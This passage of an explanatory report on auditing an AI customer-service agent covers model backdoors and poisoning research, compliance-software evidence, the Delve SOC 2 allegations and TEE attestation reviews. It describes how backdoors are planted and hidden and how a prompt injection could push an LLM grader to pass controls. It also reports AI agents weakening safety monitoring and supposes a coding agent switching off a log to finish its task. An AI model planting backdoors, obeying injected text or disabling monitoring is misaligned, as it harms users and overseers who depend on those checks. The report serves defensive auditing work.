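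Nathanson and colleagues recommend the probes for "triage and regression, not acceptance testing". For triage, the probe cuts 10,000 texts to 545 that deserve a closer look. It can also show that a new version of the model behaves differently from the last one, which is the purpose of regression testing. An acceptance test decides whether the model passes, so an auditor needs to know the error rates on models like the one under review. Nathanson and colleagues say the methods aren't ready for acceptance testing because the samples are small and the scores overlap.

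### An unchanged file can still be harmful

Fingerprints and signatures can show that a file is unchanged (its integrity), but not that it was harmless to begin with. An attacker may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If this happened before the developer signed the model, every fingerprint will still match and the signature will be genuine.

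Planting a backdoor may take little poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger followed by gibberish to the training data. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger with 250 of these documents, but 100 weren't enough.

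The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text, so it is implausible that a developer could find them by reading samples of the data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

The experiment used a simple target, gibberish, and models of up to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest commercial models, so it doesn't show that 250 documents can plant any behaviour in any model. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that switched the model's answers from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened that backdoor. When they poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

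That last result matters to the invented vendor, which fine-tuned its model on old support conversations. Strangers wrote half of that text, and one of them could have sent hundreds of messages containing a trigger. The attack would be harder than in the experiment, because the researchers also wrote the model's answers, whereas a customer doesn't control what the support staff reply. The auditor should still ask how the vendor filtered the conversations.

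In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data, then turned the models into agents through several stages of clean training. With one of two poison designs, the backdoor survived this training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and it was stronger in larger models. Without the trigger, the harmful output appeared in at most 0.06% of samples, so an auditor who sent 1,000 ordinary prompts would have at most a 45% chance of seeing it even once.

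*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that would be especially dangerous in a customer-service agent. An ordinary detail in the agent's context triggers a hidden tool call, while the customer gets the usual reply. An auditor would have to examine the log of tool calls, because the conversations alone would look normal.

### Scanning for backdoors

The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years on methods for finding backdoors in finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), compares two main approaches. Statistical analysis of the weights is fast but much less effective on large models. Searching for the trigger itself worked better but takes a lot of computing. The report describes complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem, and calls large language models a "security crisis" because there are too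 many possible inputs to search.

Microsoft's scanner uses three regularities to search for triggers with less computation. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less random. A poisoned model tends to reproduce the examples that poisoned it when prompted in the right way. A fragment of the trigger often works as well as the whole. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model and ranks its phrases by how much they act like triggers.

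In tests, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed harmful outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). However, 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. If 1% of the models that vendors download are poisoned, only about 4% of that scanner's alarms would be correct.

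The tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A backdoor that makes an agent send a different customer's record each time would be harder to detect. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which can identify the subject of a trigger without finding the trigger itself. On a model that responded to the word "DEPLOYMENT", the method ranked phrases such as "deploy" highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. An auditor would have a lead to investigate but no demonstration that the model was harmful.

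### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners may not solve the whole problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are infeasible to detect. In their example, a bank pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans, and the contractor wants to sell applicants a way to get approved by changing a few minor digits in the application.

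In one construction, the contractor adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature in those digits. The model changes its decision if the signature is valid and otherwise behaves normally. To find an input that reveals the backdoor, the bank would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. This works for any classifier, but it is a black-box result, which assumes the bank can only send inputs and read outputs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that someone who could read the weights would easily discover the check.

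Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a white-box result, in which the bank can't detect the backdoor even if it sees all the weights and the training data. The contractor uses the agreed training method and honest data, and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, one built on random features of the input and one with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in a lattice or finding a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network.

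Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend the white-box result by hiding backdoors in trained image classifiers of the kind people use. They add random noise to the weights along with the backdoor, and prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from a clean one with similar noise is as hard as a known statistical problem. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

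In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a stronger kind of secrecy for deep networks. The clean and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The proof requires a fixed random first layer, whole-number inputs, and limits on how sharply the later layers respond to changes. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which is different from making an agent leak an address. They also report that one of the 2022 white-box constructions has a weakness, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can manipulate the model at least as well as the person who planted the backdoor.

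The theory is less complete for language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction that covers them, but it is far too inefficient for practical use and requires even the model without a backdoor to contain scrambled circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes another construction. Nobody can trigger its backdoor without the key, but the backdoor isn't fully hidden from someone who reads the weights. These proofs show that an auditor who can only send a model messages should not promise to find every backdoor, but they don't show that an auditor with the weights of an ordinary language model must fail.

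Goldwasser et al. and Choudhary et al. both suggest trying to make backdoors harmless without detecting them. The trainer could prove that it followed the agreed procedure, but the proof must also cover the random numbers, which an ordinary build record may leave out. A little extra training isn't reliable, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it. For the customer-service agent, the most practical option is probably to restrict its tools, which limits the harm from both backdoors and prompt injection.

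### What the files contribute to the identity claim

The identity claim is that the model running is the one reviewers examined. The vendor should start collecting evidence when it downloads the open-weight model, by checking the developer's signature against the developer's known identity. When the vendor fine-tunes the model, it keeps a signed build record. At the review, the auditor fingerprints everything that affects the model's behaviour, including the tokenizer, the configuration and any adapters. If the vendor plans to run a compressed copy, the reviewers should examine that copy.

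This would settle the first part of the claim, that a reliable record exists of which files the reviewers examined. It wouldn't show that the rented processors load those files or that customers' messages reach those processors. An engineer could keep the reviewed model in the folder and run a different one, so proving which model is running requires evidence from the hardware or a cryptographic proof.

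The auditor should report the backdoor scan separately from the fingerprints, because a scan that finds no trigger is much weaker evidence than the firm finding that the files match. A report of no trigger should include the scanner's name, the sizes and kinds of model its makers tested it on, and how many known backdoors it missed.

If the developer of an open-weight model never signed it, the vendor can still record the files' fingerprints on the day it downloads them. The auditor can then confirm that the files have not changed since that day, but not that they match what the developer released.

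## Automatic evidence from the systems around the model

The separation claim, that one customer's data cannot reach another customer, depends on the systems around the model: the order database, the search index, the logs, and the accounts that people and programs use to reach them. Fingerprints of the model files therefore can't settle it. Compliance software can read these systems' settings every day and compare each one with a written rule. A reading is often good evidence about one setting, but the auditor also has to find out which systems the software missed and who could have changed the result.

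### How compliance software reaches a verdict

The vendor connects the software to its cloud account, staff directory, code repository and ticket system, usually with read-only access. From the cloud account, the software might collect a list of databases and whether each one encrypts its storage. From the directory, it might collect the staff accounts and whether each requires a second login factor, and from the tickets, who approved each change. It then applies rules such as "fail if any database has encryption off" and attaches each pass or fail to every control that result supports, so the same result can be used in both a SOC 2 examination and an ISO/IEC 27001 audit.

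The *Journal of Accountancy* article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) reports that these tools have replaced dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. This is an improvement because a screenshot shows only one screen, chosen by the vendor, at one moment, whereas software can check every staff account every night. But some "integrations" are only forms where an employee uploads a screenshot. An auditor should treat these screenshots as manual evidence, even if the dashboard displays them next to automatic readings.

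### One reading, from the database to the auditor

Suppose the customer-service vendor keeps orders in PostgreSQL, a common database, with row-level security switched on. The database then adds a condition to every query, so a request for all orders returns only those that match the current session's customer number. The vendor's control is that the agent's database account can read only the current customer's orders.

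At 2 a.m. each night, the software checks the database to see whether row-level security is on for the orders table, what the condition is, and whether the agent's account is exempt. The last check matters because PostgreSQL exempts the table's owner by default and always exempts accounts with a special bypass privilege. The software stores the raw results with the time, applies its rule and records a pass. Ready-made compliance software mostly checks more general settings, such as encryption and backups, so the vendor would probably have to write this check itself.

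When a dashboard shows that a check has passed, the auditor opens it to read the rule. A rule that tests only whether row-level security is on will pass even when the agent's account owns the table and can read every order. If the rule is sound, the auditor checks the raw query results against it, then reruns the query to see whether the results match.

Even when the pass is correct, the reading doesn't show what sets the session's customer number. If the shop's login system sets it, hostile text can't change it. If the model fills it in when it calls the database, a customer might persuade the agent to enter somebody else's number, and the database would then return that person's orders as designed. The auditor has to check for this by inspecting the code or attacking the agent. The reading also doesn't cover the search index.

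### Which controls software can check

Software can fully check a control that amounts to a recorded fact. If a control depends on how well people do a task, software can check the record that they did it, but not the quality of their work. Some controls consist almost entirely of judgement, so software can check little of them.

| Control | Can software check it? | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
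| The order database encrypts its storage | Fully | Confirming that the list of databases is complete |
| Every engineer's account requires a second login factor | Fully | Confirming that the list of accounts is complete |
| The vendor keeps logs for a year | Fully | Confirming that the logs record the right events |
| Staff lose access within a day of leaving | Partly | Finding contractors who were never on the staff list |
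| A second person approves each change to the agent's instructions | Partly | Judging whether the approver read the change |
| Managers review access every quarter | Partly | Judging whether they considered each account or clicked "approve all" |
| A filter checks every outgoing message | Partly | Finding out what the filter misses |
| The agent has no more permissions than it needs | No | Deciding what the agent needs |
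| Staff would respond well to a leak | No | Interviewing them and running an exercise |
| The risk assessment covers the attackers who matter | No | Knowing who might attack and how |

A dashboard that shows "98% of controls passing" can mislead even when every result is correct. The percentage may cover only the controls that software can check, and it gives a log-retention setting the same weight as the agent's permissions.

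### Language models as graders

Much of the evidence for the partly checkable controls is text, such as policies, tickets and minutes, which a language model can read and grade. Bhaladhare (2026), in *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, tested such a grader on invented evidence for three organisations of low, moderate and high maturity. Fixed rules, rather than the model, selected 30 controls for each organisation, and the tool scored each control from 0 to 5. The overall scores were 23%, 33% and 71% respectively, matching the expected order.

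Two human assessors then judged all 90 results and agreed with each other on 65 (72.2%). The model's judgments matched the assessors' consensus on 73 (81.1%).

This doesn't show that the model grades better than a person. A consensus is easier to agree with than another individual because it smooths out each assessor's unusual judgements. A fairer test would compare each assessor with a consensus of other people. With only 90 results, each figure also has a sampling error of about eight or nine percentage points either way. The human figure may matter more, since two people with the same evidence and scale disagreed on more than a quarter of the controls.

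The experiment also didn't include anyone trying to deceive the grader. In an audit, the vendor supplies the documents, and one of them could contain a prompt injection, a hidden instruction telling the auditor's tool to mark a control as satisfied. A language model is useful for finding missing documents and contradictions, because a person will check whatever it flags. Letting it pass controls is riskier, because a wrong pass may go unchecked.

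### Completeness and accuracy

Auditors have long had to test information that comes from the client before relying on it. Forvis Mazars (2024) notes that the AICPA's 2023 guide to SOC 1, the sister examination for controls over financial reporting, added guidance on validating the accuracy and completeness of such information. Automatic readings need the same testing, and Shnider (2026), in *Fraudulent GRC Allegations*, suggests asking an auditor how they validated the automation before relying on it. Shnider, who works for the assessment firm Coalfire, says a good answer should cover whether the software reached all relevant systems, whether its rules match the requirements, whether the data is current, and what happens when something fails.

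To test completeness, the auditor needs a list of systems from a source that the vendor doesn't edit. If the dashboard shows that all 12 databases are encrypted but the cloud company's bill for August lists 14, the auditor has found two that the software never checked. One might be a test copy of the order database with real addresses in it. The software's checks can also omit a whole topic. Bhaladhare found that version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no dedicated subcategory for weaknesses in the kind of search index the agent uses. Software that took its checks from that framework alone might have no checks for the index.

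To test accuracy, the auditor reads the rule, repeats the query and compares the answers. Another useful test is to cut off the software's access to one system and see what the dashboard shows. If it still shows yesterday's pass, some of the other passes may be out of date too.

The most direct test is to plant a known fault and see whether the software reports it. Online shops that take payment cards must meet the card industry's security standard, and many prove it partly through automated scans by approved companies. Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao tested these scans in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019). They built a shopping site, BuggyCart, in which they could switch 35 relevant vulnerabilities on and off, and submitted it to six scanning services. None fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and they certified sites that still had serious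 vulnerabilities. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites with their own tool and found at least one disqualifying violation on 86% of them.

The study's failure rates don't apply to compliance software, which reads settings from inside, because the study is seven years old and covers scanners that look at a website from outside. The auditor could still use the study's method by asking the vendor to create a harmless test database with encryption off and checking whether the software reports a failure the next morning.

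The auditor also has to ask whether the vendor could alter the result. The vendor's engineers might be able to edit the stored results, loosen the rule, or exclude a system that would fail the check. They could also change the setting between readings. If the software reads the database at two o'clock each night, an engineer could switch off row-level security at nine every morning and restore it at five. The software would record 184 passes between 1 March and 31 August, even though the control was off during every working day. A log of every change to the setting would reveal this, provided the engineer couldn't edit the log. The auditor should collect the change log from an account the engineers don't control, along with the history of the rules and exclusions.

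Some of the accounts that can change these things may belong to AI agents. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its own agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. If the customer-service vendor gives a coding agent administrative access, that agent could switch off a log to finish a task, possibly without any employee knowing. The managers could then sign a false statement in good faith. An auditor who asks which employees can change the monitoring should also ask which agents can, and check the answer against the list of permissions.

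### Machine-readable packages

Compliance software produces results in its maker's own format, which makes them hard to compare or recheck. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a common format for the documents in a security assessment. It covers the catalogue of controls, the system's security plan, the assessment plan, the results and the list of faults to repair. For the database reading, the results file would contain an observation and a finding. The observation would give the method, the time and a link to the raw answers, and the finding would mark the control as satisfied or not satisfied.

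A buyer with 50 suppliers could then use a program to list every supplier whose evidence is more than a month old. But OSCAL standardises only the format, so a false statement can still be valid OSCAL.

### FedRAMP 20x

The largest trial of this kind of evidence comes from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. Under its older route, Rev5, providers write long narratives on how they meet NIST's SP 800-53 controls. Under the new route, 20x, they show that they meet key security indicators, which are short statements of a result, such as "every user logs in with a phishing-resistant method". Knox Systems (2026), which sells FedRAMP services, counts 56 indicators at the Low level and 61 at Moderate. 20x providers supply machine-readable evidence, much of it from automatic checks that they keep running after approval.

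FedRAMP began with a pilot at the Low level from April to September 2025. According to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, FedRAMP received 26 complete packages, many more than it expected, and finished reviewing 13. FedRAMP (2025) announced the first four approvals in July, including one for Vanta, which sells compliance software. That approval concerned the security of Vanta's service and doesn't show that Vanta reads its customers' systems accurately.

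The second pilot, at the Moderate level, ran from November 2025 to March 2026. FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions, approved a first group in March and had approved six more providers by 27 April. Reviews went faster when providers stated clearly what would count as a failure and when the independent assessor had read the code behind the checks. Assessors therefore still had plenty to do, but their work had partly shifted from reading narratives to reading code. They liked the collaboration but were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover. This is a serious weakness because two approvals may rest on very different amounts of work.

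In May 2026, the programme replaced the old levels with Classes A to D, and in June FedRAMP announced that 20x was no longer a pilot (*Propelling Change*, 2026). Providers must now check their application package within the seven days before they apply (FedRAMP, 2026), and Class C, roughly the old Moderate level, also requires a fresh independent assessment. FedRAMP's official log (2026) records the first full Class C certification on 2 November. Since October, FedRAMP's public marketplace has listed pilot and full certifications separately, so buyers can see which a service holds. Class D, the highest, was still a pilot in November.

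Rev5 providers must adopt the new rules by 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. FedRAMP (2026) proposed in January that Rev5 providers also produce machine-readable packages. It publishes its own data formats for these packages and a tool that checks whether a file follows them.

Some AI services have been approved under FedRAMP 20x, but few details are public. *FedRAMP 20x Implementation*, a commercial guide, reports that three providers prioritized as AI services completed Low approvals in January 2026. It also counts 12 approvals from the first pilot and calls this a 46% success rate, which is misleading because FedRAMP had reviewed only half of the packages by the end of the pilot. FedRAMP added ChatGPT to its list of priority AI services in September 2025, which speeds up the review but is not an approval. The 20x indicators cover the cloud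 service as a whole, so an approved chatbot could still follow malicious instructions in an email.

The pilots showed that providers can supply this kind of evidence and reviewers can use it. FedRAMP's published lessons are about speed, clarity and effort. They don't include a comparison of how many security failures the old and new methods detect, so whether 20x detects more is still unknown.

Class A relies on older evidence. Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* explains that, under the proposal behind Class A, a provider maps an existing assessment to some of the indicators. SOC 2 Type II is the first assessment FedRAMP accepts for this purpose. A weak SOC 2 report could therefore weaken a federal certification, and a 2026 dispute over hundreds of SOC 2 reports showed that some of them may be weak.

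### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American startup founded in 2023, sells compliance software and helps its clients obtain SOC 2 reports. In December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed several hundred of its clients to say that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, replied that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, that the claims of fraud were false, and that the clients' audit reports remained valid.

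Sherry reported in *The Delve Scandal*, for the business magazine Inc., that a pseudonymous client published a long analysis of the leaked files on 18 March 2026. DeepDelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, gave clients made-up minutes of board meetings to adopt, and sent the results to audit firms that signed without checking. DeepDelver also alleges that many of the company's integrations were forms for uploading screenshots.

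The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 shared the same sentence about scanning devices. A sentence with the same grammatical mistake appeared in 492. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable opinion before the client had described its systems or signed anything. All 259 Type II reports recorded that the auditor couldn't test the response to security incidents because there had been none, with the same word missing from that sentence each time. They also recorded that no client had made a significant change to key staff or lost a customer during the period.

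According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve denied the allegations, saying that it doesn't issue audit reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, that clients can choose their auditor, and that the allegedly fake evidence was standard templates. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that on 3 April the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. The startup investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. In coverage reposted by Infinity Compliance, Kaushik apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth and offered all customers free repeat audits and penetration tests.

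The much-quoted figure of 493 is the number of files that share a sentence. It doesn't show that the files are the same throughout, and some of the 494 files were test documents with entries such as "sdf" in place of a company name. Shared wording in a description of controls is also consistent with Delve's explanation that it supplied templates.

That explanation works less well for the conclusions, which the auditor has to reach independently. The absence of incidents is only moderately suspicious. If each client had a 1% chance of an incident in its three-month period, there would be about a 7% chance (0.99^259) that none of the 259 had one. It is harder to explain why no client lost a customer. If each had even a 5% chance of losing one, the chance that none did would be about two in a million.

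Delve could answer that these were placeholders for the auditor to correct. The dispute then depends on whether the auditors did any testing and changed the drafts before signing. DeepDelver compared drafts with some of the published reports and found that only the audit firm's digital signature differed. This is the most damaging part of the analysis, but it covers far fewer reports than the headline figure, and only the auditors' working files could show what they tested.

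ComplianceHub describes a class action in Texas against Delve, Mercor (a recruiting startup), and the company behind LiteLLM, an open-source library for connecting to AI models. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, and Mercor lost data as a result. Mercor was not a Delve client, but LiteLLM had obtained its security certifications through Delve, and the plaintiffs allege that those were fabricated. Even if they prove this, they may struggle to show that the fabrication caused the loss, because a genuine audit might not have stopped the attackers from stealing the login they used to publish the malicious versions.

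The AICPA announced that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it did not name, and that it would act against members who had broken professional standards. In May, Chio (2026) described the allegations as unproven in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. As of early December 2026, no court, regulator or professional body is known to have ruled on them.

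The AICPA changed how it checks auditors. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Peer reviewers who see warning signs, such as an implausibly short timetable, may now pull about five files from different partners in the firm and look for identical risk assessments, samples and tests. Under the accountants' ethics guidance in Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026), a contract with a software provider can threaten an auditor's independence if it limits the auditor's control over scope, timing or access to evidence.

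### Signs a reader could have noticed

A shop that received one of the disputed reports could have noticed several problems without seeing the leak. Most of the examples below come from DeepDelver's analysis.

- The system description would fit almost any company. One sentence in the drafts lists "database, networking devices, virtual servers, etc." without naming anything specific to the client.
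- A result doesn't match its control. For a control on maintaining cyber insurance, the auditor's result was that there had been no cyber incidents to test.
- The report claims more than the auditor tested. One client's report named all five SOC 2 categories, but the tests covered only security.
- The licence number under the opinion belongs to a different audit firm from the one on the cover.
- Several controls went untested because nothing had happened: no incident, no change of key staff and no departing customer.
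- The auditor relied mostly on asking the client. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* gives this as a mark of a rushed report.
- The vendor's public security page lists a penetration test, but the vendor can't produce the tester's report. DeepDelver describes losing sales after buyers asked for documents like this.

The price would have been a warning to Delve's clients, though the businesses that relied on the reports would not have seen it. DeepDelver's company was first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, and was later offered SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test for $6,000. Even if all of that money had gone to the penetration testers, they would have been paid $30 an hour.

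The strongest sign is identical text in different clients' reports, which someone with only one report cannot see. A bank with SOC 2 reports from 100 suppliers can remove the company names and use a program to search for long shared passages. Honest audit firms also reuse standard wording for their tests, so the bank should focus on identical results, sample sizes and exceptions, which ought to differ between companies.

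## Evidence that outsiders can recheck by cryptography or proof

Outsiders can recheck some kinds of evidence with less reliance on the vendor's word. A processor can sign a statement about the software it is running, a vendor can prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular reply, and a programmer can prove that a piece of code never fails in a certain way. Outsiders still have to trust something else, such as the maker of the processor. By contrast, readers of the disputed SOC 2 reports could not repeat the tests behind them, and even an honest configuration reading usually comes from an account that the vendor controls.

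### Remote attestation step by step

The auditor of the customer-service agent has fingerprints of the reviewed model's files but can't yet show that the rented processors load those files. Remote attestation can provide that evidence. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden from the machine's operator. AMD's version encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine, so the cloud company's staff should see only scrambled data.

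Suppose an online shop's server is about to send a customer's message to the agent.

1. As the protected machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads, known as the measurement.
2. The shop's server sends a random number. The processor puts this number, the measurement and a public encryption key into a short statement, and signs it with a key held in the chip.
3. The shop's server checks the signature using a certificate from the chip's maker. It then compares the measurement with the value the vendor has published for the approved software.
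4. If everything matches, the server encrypts the message with the public key from the statement. Only the measured software has the matching private key. If anything differs, the server sends nothing.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old statement. The vendor should publish the approved value in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed, so that a malicious version would at least leave a trace.

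The measurement often leaves out the model's weights, which are large and load later. The measured program therefore has to contain the fingerprints of the reviewed files and load only files that match them. To confirm this, the auditor reads the program's source code, builds the program and checks that the result has the published measurement. If the agent's standing instructions or an adapter come from a file that is neither measured nor fingerprinted, the vendor can change the agent's behaviour without invalidating the attestation. The graphics processor that runs the model needs its own attestation.

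The identity claim also requires all customer traffic to reach the approved machines. If the shop's server checks the attestation on every connection, the shop doesn't need the vendor's routing logs, because a machine running different software can't read its messages. If the vendor's web server receives the messages first and does the check for the shop, the shop has to trust that server too.

### Meta's Private Processing

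Meta's Private Processing gives WhatsApp users AI summaries of their chats. Meta promises that sending messages to the service does not make them available to Meta, WhatsApp or anyone else. Because Meta runs the machines, the protection has to work against Meta's own engineers. The user's phone checks the service's attestation before it sends anything.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes an examination of the service before its launch. Six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on it, with full access to the source code. They reported 28 findings, eight of high severity.

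Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that four of the high-severity flaws could have let an attacker defeat the protection while the attestation still looked valid. An insider could have made the system run malicious code by altering settings that it loaded after taking the measurement. The measurement also left out the description of the machine's hardware, so a false description could have given an attacker access to protected memory. The phone relied on the server's own statement of its firmware version, so an attacker could have hidden the use of old firmware with known weaknesses. The attestation contained no fresh random number, so someone who broke into one protected machine once could have impersonated it indefinitely.

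Meta fixed all four problems before launch. Of the 28 findings, it fixed 16, partly fixed four and left eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits writes in its article that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. Buyers who read only the article could miss that the full report lists two of the four partly fixed findings as high severity.

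NCC Group examined the same service in the first half of 2025, and *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 findings from 115 person-days of work. One of the three that NCC Group considered most notable was that an attacker could have kept using an old version of the software with known vulnerabilities, because nothing checked how recent the proof of publication was. Trail of Bits had a very similar finding, that published versions never expire, but rated it informational. Counts of "high" findings from different firms are therefore a poor basis for comparing services.

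Both teams also criticised how little outsiders could learn from the published software. Meta planned to release the finished program files, but outsiders could not rebuild them from public source code, which Trail of Bits rated a high-severity finding. A matching measurement proves that the phone has reached the published program, but someone still has to work out what that program does, which is much harder without the source. Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users must trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in the parts that are not open source.

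### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute runs AI tasks for phones on Google's servers. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises NCC Group's 100 person-days of work on the system and lists 11 findings, none of high severity. Two of the three medium-severity findings would let an attacker overload a server, and the third would sometimes let an insider match a request to a user by its timing. All 11 have the status "Reported", and Google said it was working on them.

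Google's shorter list of findings does not show that its service was more secure than Meta's, because NCC Group's review excluded the AMD-based platform that protects several of Google's servers. Five of the eight high-severity findings at Meta concerned that kind of platform or the way the phone checks it.

Google's phones also leave the measurement check to a central Google system, which checks each server's attestation and issues a token. Another Google system decrypts users' requests only for servers that hold a token. Anderson and colleagues judge this a strong defence against a rogue administrator, but Google as a whole could still order the central system to issue a false token. At the time, only Google and auditors it had given internal access could check whether the components had been compromised.

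Google says an external auditor "validated" that the design meets strict privacy and security guidelines, but the auditor describes a more limited review. To check that a crashing program wouldn't save users' data, for example, the consultants watched over a shared screen while Google's staff made three programs crash. They also had to accept Google's statement that no other program handles raw user data. Google promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

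### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple promises that only the user can access personal data sent to its *Private Cloud Compute* service. The user's device sends requests only to machines whose software appears in a public log. According to SecurityWeek, Apple has released the source code of key components and pays researchers $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws.

Outsiders can therefore examine more of Apple's software than of Google's, but they still have to trust Apple. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that Apple's attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple could certify a machine with no protections, and the user's device would accept it.

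Apple has tried to fill this gap by commissioning an accountant's examination of the controls over its provisioning system, which decides which machines receive a certificate. Each machine has to pass five checks first, and the process requires several people to take part. EY (2026) concluded with reasonable assurance that these controls were effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026.

EY's report is useful evidence on the point that cryptography can't settle, but EY gives no opinion on the AI services themselves and did not examine physical security at the three outside data-centre companies that Apple uses. Accountants normally write SOC 3 reports like this one for the general public, but an attached notice bars ordinary readers from relying on it.

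| Service | Reviewer and effort | Findings | Outcome | Outside the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Hess and colleagues, 12 engineer-weeks | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 16 fixed, 4 partly fixed, 8 not fixed | Attempts at physical tampering; AMD and Nvidia firmware |
| Meta | Bakos Lang and colleagues, 115 person-days | 21 | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks | Other companies' services and procedures |
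| Google | Anderson and colleagues, 100 person-days | 11: 3 medium, 4 low, 4 informational | All "Reported"; Google working on them | AMD-based platform; phone apps |
| Apple | EY, covering 12 months | No list of findings | Favourable opinion on provisioning controls | AI services; data-centre companies' controls |

### Physical attacks and the chip maker

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 to read protected memory on Intel processors and defeat attestation on AMD processors. WireTap extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with equipment costing less than $1,000. TEE.fail extended such results to newer servers from both companies. It also showed that someone with a stolen key could make an AI workload falsely appear to run under Nvidia's protection.

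All three attacks require physical access to a machine. Intel and AMD replied that they don't design their products to resist such attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix.

The results weaken one judgement in the reviews of Meta's service. Bakos Lang and colleagues had considered physical attacks improbable, partly because the attacker would need custom tools and advanced skills, but two months later the tools cost less than a laptop. Hess and colleagues were more cautious and recommended tamper-evident protection for the servers, along with records of who had held each processor. They did not attempt any physical attacks.

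A stolen attestation key is especially damaging because whoever has it can falsely attest, from anywhere, that a machine is running software that it isn't. A dishonest vendor could buy one server, extract its key and use it to vouch for machines with no protection. It helps that the customer-service vendor rents its processors and so has no physical access to them. But the shop's server also has to reject attestations from any chip that isn't on the cloud company's list. The lack of a similar restriction was one of the high-severity findings at Meta.

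Even without an attack, users have to trust the company that designed the chip, since it could include a way to copy the data. They could avoid this if the service computed on encrypted data without decrypting it. Cryptographers can already do this for simple tasks, but Anderson and colleagues say modern AI needs millions to billions of times more computation than those tasks.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

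An outside evaluator may want to keep its test questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them, and the developer won't hand over the weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can let the evaluator test the model without either side revealing the questions or the weights to the other.

The model's owner and the owner of the test questions first agree on a program that runs the tests and releases only the scores. Each checks the attestation from the trusted execution environment (TEE), then sends it the encrypted model or questions. The program runs the model on the questions and produces a signed result with the scores and fingerprints of the model, the questions and the program. A customer can later compare the model's fingerprint with that of the model in service.

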